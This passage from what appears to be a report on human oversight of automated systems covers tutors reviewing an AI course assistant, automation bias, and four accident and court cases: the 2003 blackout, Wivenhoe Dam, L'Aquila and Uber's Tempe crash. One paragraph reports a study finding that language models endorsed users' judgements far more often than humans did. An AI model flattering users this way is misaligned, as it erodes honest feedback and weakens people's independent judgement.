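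In the second study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors during their real work on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped the course's 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. A researcher sat in on 12 weekly meetings, and the tutors took part in two workshops and filled in four questionnaires. In the ninth week, the researchers changed the tutors' screen in response to their complaints.

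The tutors found the work repetitive, though not too heavy, and could not tell whether it did any good. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Their doubts were reasonable, because the team used their comments to change the assistant only once during the period. As the weeks passed, the tutors brought the task up less and less in their meetings. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had very little causal power, and this reduced their motivation.

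The tutors also did not know what standard to apply. One realised they had called something a problem in one conversation and its opposite a problem in another. The researchers conclude that no screen design can solve this, because someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave. An official reviewing the flood model faces the same difficulty until the council decides how to weigh the beach against the homes.

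Some of the changes to the screen helped. The tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to read and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other, which they had already been doing through private channels. All but one felt a greater sense of mastery over the task. However, they had only about three weeks with the new screen, at the busiest time of term.

Some tutors also valued the task because they learned from the assistant's answers. The researchers consider this a danger because an overseer who learns a subject from a system gradually loses the independent view she needs to judge that system's answers. Dependence develops more slowly this way than by following a single recommendation, and an override rate would not reveal it.

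These studies relied on self-reports, which can be wrong. The tutors said that the sharing page had created a sense of community, but all but one then rated the task as sociable as before or less so. The researchers also sorted the tutors' remarks into five categories from their own earlier framework, which made them likely to find evidence for those categories. Above all, neither study measured how many errors the overseers caught. An overseer who finds the work meaningful may be more attentive, but she may also miss the same faults as before.

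Few studies of this kind last longer. Faas and colleagues cite one by Ehsan and colleagues, who followed the use of AI in radiation oncology for a year, and interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues with developers who oversee software agents. According to Faas and colleagues, both mainly describe damage to people's mastery of their work and their control over it. The tutors also complained about mastery, but had few complaints about control.

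### Oversight as a matter of human relationships

The tutors' private channels suggest that people oversee a system partly by talking to each other. Banks (2026) argues more generally in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professional expertise comes from dealing with other people, and that an overseer's ability to correct a system therefore does too. Overseers depend on colleagues, on the system's developers, and on the people affected by its decisions. Laws such as the AI Act, however, treat oversight mainly as a matter between one person and one system.

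AI may weaken the first of these ties. A doctor who gets a confident answer from a system has less reason to ask a colleague. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. Someone who gets used to such agreement may find a colleague's criticism harder to accept. Banks wants professionals to help choose and repair the data a system uses, and to monitor the system alongside its developers. With that arrangement, a hotline worker could have told a developer that the tool had given a low score to a family with a long history in the county's records.

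The essay is an opinion piece and does not test whether overseers with closer ties catch more errors. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since wrong advice from a human expert misled physicians in experiments about as often as wrong advice from an AI. A colleague is most useful when she knows something the overseer and the system do not. If both officers at the barrier have looked only at the software's forecast, their agreement is not further evidence that the forecast is right.

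Affected people often have information that a decision-support tool lacks. The Allegheny workers had each caller's account, which was not in the tool's data. A resident of the low streets who calls to report water coming up through the drains gives the duty officer equally useful information, provided someone answers the phone and has permission to wake her.

Managers also matter, although Banks does not discuss them separately. In Allegheny County, a manager had to approve some overrides. Only the people running the course could have given the tutors the missing standard.

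### Where field and laboratory results clash

The hotline workers seem to have resisted wrong advice much better than people in experiments, even though they followed it nearly as often. They went along with 57% of wrong mandatory labels, while students in a flight simulation followed 65% of false prompts. But students without the aid almost never made the errors that false prompts caused, whereas the hotline workers investigated about 45% of all calls. A wrong label may therefore have raised their investigation rate by around 12 points, and probably less, since the mislabelled families were likely to be riskier than average.

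Access to other information cannot be the whole explanation, because the students had it too. They had instruments they knew were always right, but they had to remember to check them while busy with another task. A hotline worker has to hear the call to do her job. This suggests that evidence protects people better when it reaches them in the normal course of work than when they have to seek it out. An experimenter could test this by requiring some participants to read a gauge aloud and giving others the same gauge on a second screen.

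The type of task may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as whether an engine is on fire. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts, which everyone expects to be wrong some of the time. The hotline's score was a forecast, so workers may have felt freer to disagree with it. The council's flood model also makes forecasts, so if this explanation is right, officials may be less likely to follow it blindly than the experiments with physicians suggest, and more likely to ignore it when it is right.

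Experimenters also decide how often a system fails and make sure that people see its output. Some have made the system wrong in at least half of cases, while most of the hotline's scores were right or nearly right. A volunteer who has agreed to work with an AI for an hour can't stop using it, as many of the doctors in TRICORDER could. Laboratory studies are therefore likely to miss disuse.

Field studies have their own selection problem, which may make overseers look better than they usually are. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, faults like the hotline's are not unusual, but organisations rarely disclose them. An organisation whose staff had followed the wrong scores would have had more reason not to disclose the fault.

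Experience of working without the score may prove the most important difference, but it will be lost as staff leave. All the hotline workers who started before August 2016 had it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The county could find out by giving both groups the same recorded calls with some of the scores altered. If the newer staff followed more of the wrong scores, the county would need to start training people without the tool before the last of the earlier hires left.

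## Accident inquiries and court cases

Organisations rarely publish their faults, but after a death or a large loss, investigators can demand their logs, phone recordings and video. Four cases from North America, Australia and Italy show what the people in charge saw and did as a decision went wrong, and who was held accountable.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost electricity. Some parts of the United States were without power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio.

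FirstEnergy's operators relied on software that raised an alarm whenever a line switched off or a voltage left its limits. That afternoon the software stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. Nobody had set up a warning for a failure of the alarm system. The rest of the computer system kept collecting correct measurements, but the operators would have had to search many screens by hand to spot a change, and they saw no reason to do so.

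| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company phones about a line that briefly switched off |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and a backup takes over the frozen alarm program |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines fails because of overgrown trees |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
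| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:06 | Another major line fails, and the failures soon spread beyond Ohio |

The operators faced ordinary uncertainty about which part of the grid would fail next. Industry rules required them to keep the grid able to withstand any single failure and to be ready for another within 30 minutes. Just before the line failed at 15:05, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. After that, the operators did not know what state the grid was in.

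The neighbouring company reported the line, but an operator dismissed the call because his own system showed nothing wrong. A nuclear plant, field staff and the regional grid coordinator also phoned to report signs of trouble. The computer staff received automatic messages about both servers but did not warn the control room, and after the restart they did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. The operators assumed that no alarm meant no problem, like the students who missed events their aid failed to announce. They had less excuse than the students in one respect, because the alarm software had failed before.

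The two groups did not discuss the alarms until 15:42, almost an hour and a half after the alarms had stopped working. They considered a full restart and reasonably decided against it. The operators thought the grid was already in a precarious state, and a restart would have left them with even less information until it finished.

The Task Force also calculated that, to stop the blackout from spreading, the operators would have had to cut off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the line failed at 16:06. That was roughly 22% of the area's demand, but only 2% of what the blackout eventually cut off. An operator who did this would have deliberately blacked out a large part of two cities, and could never have proved that doing so had prevented a much larger blackout.

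The investigators named four groups of causes. FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its system, did not keep its operators informed about the state of the grid, and did not trim its trees. The regional coordinators, who should have noticed the problem, lacked up-to-date information. NERC, the industry's reliability organisation, found seven violations of its rules, four by FirstEnergy and three by the coordinators. But compliance was voluntary, so NERC could not fine anyone. In 2005 Congress passed a law that made such rules enforceable.

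### Rain forecasts at Wivenhoe Dam

Unlike the Ohio operators, who lacked basic information about current conditions, the engineers at Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Queensland, knew how much water they had but had to decide how far to trust rain forecasts. The dam stores drinking water and has space above that for about 1.45 million megalitres of floodwater. As heavy rain fell in January 2011, the engineers had to choose how quickly to release water to keep some of this space free.

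Releasing water early can flood bridges and low-lying land unnecessarily if the expected rain doesn't come. Waiting avoids this, but if the rain comes, the engineers may have to release a huge amount of water at once to save the dam. The catchment covers about 7,000 square kilometres, so if 70% of an extra 100 millimetres of rain ran into the lake, it would fill about a third of the flood space.

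The engineers worked from a manual with four strategies, ranging from keeping rural bridges open to protecting the dam itself. They had to choose a strategy partly by predicting how high the lake would rise, using the best available forecasts of rain and river flow. Their computer model could include forecast rain, but they relied mainly on predictions that used only the rain that had already fallen. On 11 January the lake rose so high that they had to increase releases sharply to protect the dam. Thousands of homes and businesses downstream flooded, although some of the water came from rivers that the dam does not control.

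The owner of a flooded shop sued on behalf of thousands of people in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019). The Supreme Court of New South Wales found the water authority Seqwater, the state-owned company SunWater and the State of Queensland liable for negligence. The judge concluded that the engineers had not followed the manual, because they should have taken the forecasts into account and released more water earlier. The defendants were vicariously liable, meaning they were legally responsible for the engineers' negligence, according to Maurice Blackburn, the law firm that ran the case. The judge assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater and 20% to the state.

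Acting on a forecast can be justified even if the forecast is usually wrong. Suppose an early release does A$10 million of damage, while waiting adds A$200 million if the heavy rain arrives. Releasing early is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of that rain is above 5%. If the chance is 10%, engineers who follow this rule will cause needless damage nine times out of ten, and the people they flood will have a grievance each time, while engineers who wait will look sensible unless the heavy rain arrives.

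Seqwater appealed and won in 2021. *Water authority levels a dam good defence* (Barry Nilsson, 2021), a law firm's note on the appeal, explains that the main issue was which standard of care applied. The ordinary standard requires reasonable care. Under section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act, a public authority is in breach only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no authority with the same functions could properly consider it reasonable. The Court of Appeal applied this lower standard and held that Seqwater had met it.

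The appeal therefore did not establish that the engineers had made the best use of the forecasts. A poor decision can still be one that some sensible authority might have made. This leniency has a good reason, since an authority that had to pay for every misjudged flood might release water to avoid lawsuits rather than damage. But it also means that people downstream bear the losses from all but extreme mistakes.

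SunWater and the state had meanwhile agreed to settle for A$440 million, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2021, four months before Seqwater won its appeal. Seqwater therefore paid no damages, although the trial judge had assigned it the largest share of liability. SunWater and the state paid the settlement even though their own appeals might have overturned the finding against them.

### Prediction and reassurance in L'Aquila

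On 6 April 2009, an earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila killed 309 people. Unlike the water releases at Wivenhoe, the earthquake was outside anyone's control. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and a local technician had alarmed people by claiming that he could predict earthquakes from radon gas. On 31 March, six scientists and engineers met officials in L'Aquila to assess the risk. That day, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy.

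In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and the six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Scientists around the world protested that the court was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. Some warned that experts would stop giving advice if they could go to prison for it.

The prosecution had instead accused the experts of assessing the risk superficially and helping to reassure the public. Skeptical Inquirer's *Italian Court Acquits Six Convicted Seismologists* (2016) notes that the trial judge found the assessment inadequate and thought it had wrongly reassured people. Relatives of some victims testified that their families used to spend the night outdoors after strong tremors, but had stayed inside this time because of what the authorities said.

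Someone can be right about prediction and still mislead people. Suppose a series of tremors raises the chance of a destructive earthquake in the next week from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. An expert can truthfully say that an earthquake remains very unlikely, since there is a 99.9% chance that none will happen. But the danger is also 100 times greater than usual, and that may be enough to persuade a family in an old stone house to sleep in the car. People who hear only that there is no danger cannot make that choice. The claim that small tremors make a large one less likely by releasing energy was also scientifically wrong.

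The trial judge gave his reasons in 943 pages. According to Physics World, he blamed the experts for taking part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by Guido Bertolaso, head of the Civil Protection Department. Investigators had a recording of a phone call in which Bertolaso discussed the meeting beforehand.

In November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the judges cleared him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13. The prosecutor complained that the verdict put all the blame on De Bernardinis and his department. In November 2015 Italy's highest court rejected the appeals against the experts' acquittal. INGV, the national geophysics institute, where some of the defendants had worked, says this confirmed that the six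 had committed no crime. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that the court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction.

The result fits the distinction between prediction and communication fairly well, since the only conviction upheld was that of the person who had made the reassuring public statements. It does not settle what duty the experts had to the public. They knew enough to see that the statement about energy was wrong, and any of them could have corrected it in the six days before the earthquake. But De Bernardinis gave his interview before the meeting, and his department was in charge of what the public was told. Advisers who must check and correct every official's remarks may stop advising. It would have been best to agree in advance on who would speak for the experts and to have one of them check the message, but that would have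 been up to the department.

Bertolaso was not among the seven. Eos reported in its coverage of the appeal that the prosecutor had not yet decided whether to charge him. He later stood trial, and a court in L'Aquila acquitted him in 2016.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's overseer could have seen the danger for herself, whereas the people of L'Aquila had to rely on what experts told them. KPBS (2019) reported that the car's software had not recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

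| Seconds before impact | Car's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 3.9 | Expects the object to continue along the next lane | Still looking down, at a point when an attentive driver would probably see Herzberg |
| 2.0 | Classifies the object as a bicycle in the next lane | Reaches the last moment when full braking could stop the car in time |
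| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking | Looks up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The software changed its classification of Herzberg several times and discarded the record of where she had been at each change, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the software would only slow the car gradually. Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies, but the software did not alert her when the second began. Someone who waited for the alert would have had a fifth of a second to act.

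The NTSB concluded that the operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching the road. Phone records showed that her account had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no sign of this.

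The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while its competitor Cruise still used two. The remaining operator had to do both operators' jobs, although a new tablet had simplified the second operator's work. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found that 18 operators had broken its phone policy, and it dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

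Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because the radars in Volvo's and Uber's systems could interfere with each other and the brakes could not handle commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. Its system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but in a separate closed-course test, the car also either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly. Uber later found a way to run both systems together, which suggests that it could have done so before the crash.

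The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. This may be right, but she began streaming before the car reached a public road, so she did not lose attention gradually during that trip, as volunteers did in the monitoring experiments. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control and may have developed the habit then. Recordings of those trips might have shown whether she did.

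The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors decided separately whether to bring charges. In March 2019 a county attorney in Arizona said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash.

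### Did responsibility follow the power to prevent the harm?

The four cases differ in who could have changed the outcome and how long they had to do it:

| Case | Who could have prevented or reduced the harm | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout | FirstEnergy's managers over years; its operators and computer staff, and the regional coordinators, over two hours | Investigators blamed the organisations, but NERC could not penalise them |
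| Wivenhoe | The people who wrote and approved the manual, over years; the engineers over several days | A court held three bodies liable; two settled and the third won its appeal |
| L'Aquila | Builders and owners over decades; officials and experts over six days | A court convicted seven people; only the official's conviction stood |
| Tempe | Uber over months; the operator for a few seconds | Prosecutors charged only the operator |

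The two accident inquiries matched responsibility to power most closely. The Task Force looked beyond the operators to FirstEnergy's planning, tree trimming and communications. The NTSB held the operator primarily responsible but also criticised Uber and the state of Arizona. Neither inquiry could punish anyone, which may have made it easier to spread responsibility widely.

In each case, the criminal courts ultimately held one person close to the event responsible. Neither was simply a scapegoat, because De Bernardinis chose his words and the Tempe operator could have watched the road. She is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, because she had real control over one car. Uber, her employer, had more control, and its decisions affected 40 cars in Tempe alone.

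Prosecutors may charge the person closest to the event partly because the causal chain is easier to prove. They could argue that Herzberg would have lived if the operator had looked up, whereas a second operator would only have improved her chances. If each of two operators looks away 34% of the time, independently of the other, at least one watches the road 88% of the time, compared with 66% for one operator alone. That improvement matters a great deal across a fleet, but a defence lawyer could say that both operators might have been looking away that night. Two operators might also rely on each other to watch, which would reduce the gain.

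In the Wivenhoe case, the law placed responsibility on organisations from the start, since the claimants did not need the engineers to pay. Making organisations responsible suits a flood better than a criminal trial does, because an employer can change its manual and training as well as pay compensation. But who paid depended on when each defendant settled, and little on how much of the flood each could have prevented.

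These comparisons also depend on how investigators define a cause. The Task Force deliberately linked causes to the organisations whose duty was to anticipate and prepare for failures. Its list of causes is therefore partly a list of neglected duties, so a match between the two is unsurprising. An investigator looking for physical causes might have listed the hot weather and the trees first.

### Hindsight and the cases nobody investigates

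Investigators know the outcome of the decisions they review, and in 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know an outcome judge it more foreseeable than people who don't. A phone call about a line in Ohio now looks like an obvious warning, but the operator received it on an ordinary afternoon, with nothing on his screen to support it. A judge who knows how much rain fell on Brisbane has to imagine reading the forecast without that knowledge. The lower standard of care in the Wivenhoe appeal gives some protection against hindsight bias, but it also protects poor decisions.

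Participants may also reconstruct their own reasoning afterwards. In 2012, a public inquiry into the Queensland floods found that the engineers' report was misleading about which strategies they had followed. The state's misconduct commission investigated the engineers and cleared them. People under pressure may honestly remember their decisions as more orderly than they were, so a log written at the time is better evidence than a report written weeks later. Even a log may contain later additions. A FirstEnergy operator's log mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the investigators could not tell whether he wrote this at the time.

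Failures are also a biased sample of decisions. Nobody held an inquiry when FirstEnergy's alarms failed earlier without a blackout. Officials have presumably reassured many other towns during series of tremors that ended without an earthquake, without being prosecuted. These four cases are an even narrower selection because they are famous partly for their disputed verdicts, so they can't show how often inquiries and courts assign responsibility wrongly.

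The same behaviour can be harmless many times before it leads to an accident. About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. At the speed limit of 45 miles an hour, a car travels more than half a kilometre in that time. If Herzberg had crossed then, the investigators would have had a much longer lapse to explain. The crash they did investigate would not have happened if she had crossed a few seconds later.

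Without records of uneventful trips, nobody can calculate how dangerous an operator's behaviour is. Suppose investigators find that the operator was looking at a phone in 80% of serious test-car crashes. If operators do this on 30% of all trips, a trip with phone use is about nine times as likely to end in a serious crash as one without. If they do it on 75% of trips, it is only about 1.3 times as likely. The crash files would be the same in both cases. Uber's cameras could have shown how often operators looked at their phones across all trips, but managers usually watched the recordings only after someone had reported a possible violation.
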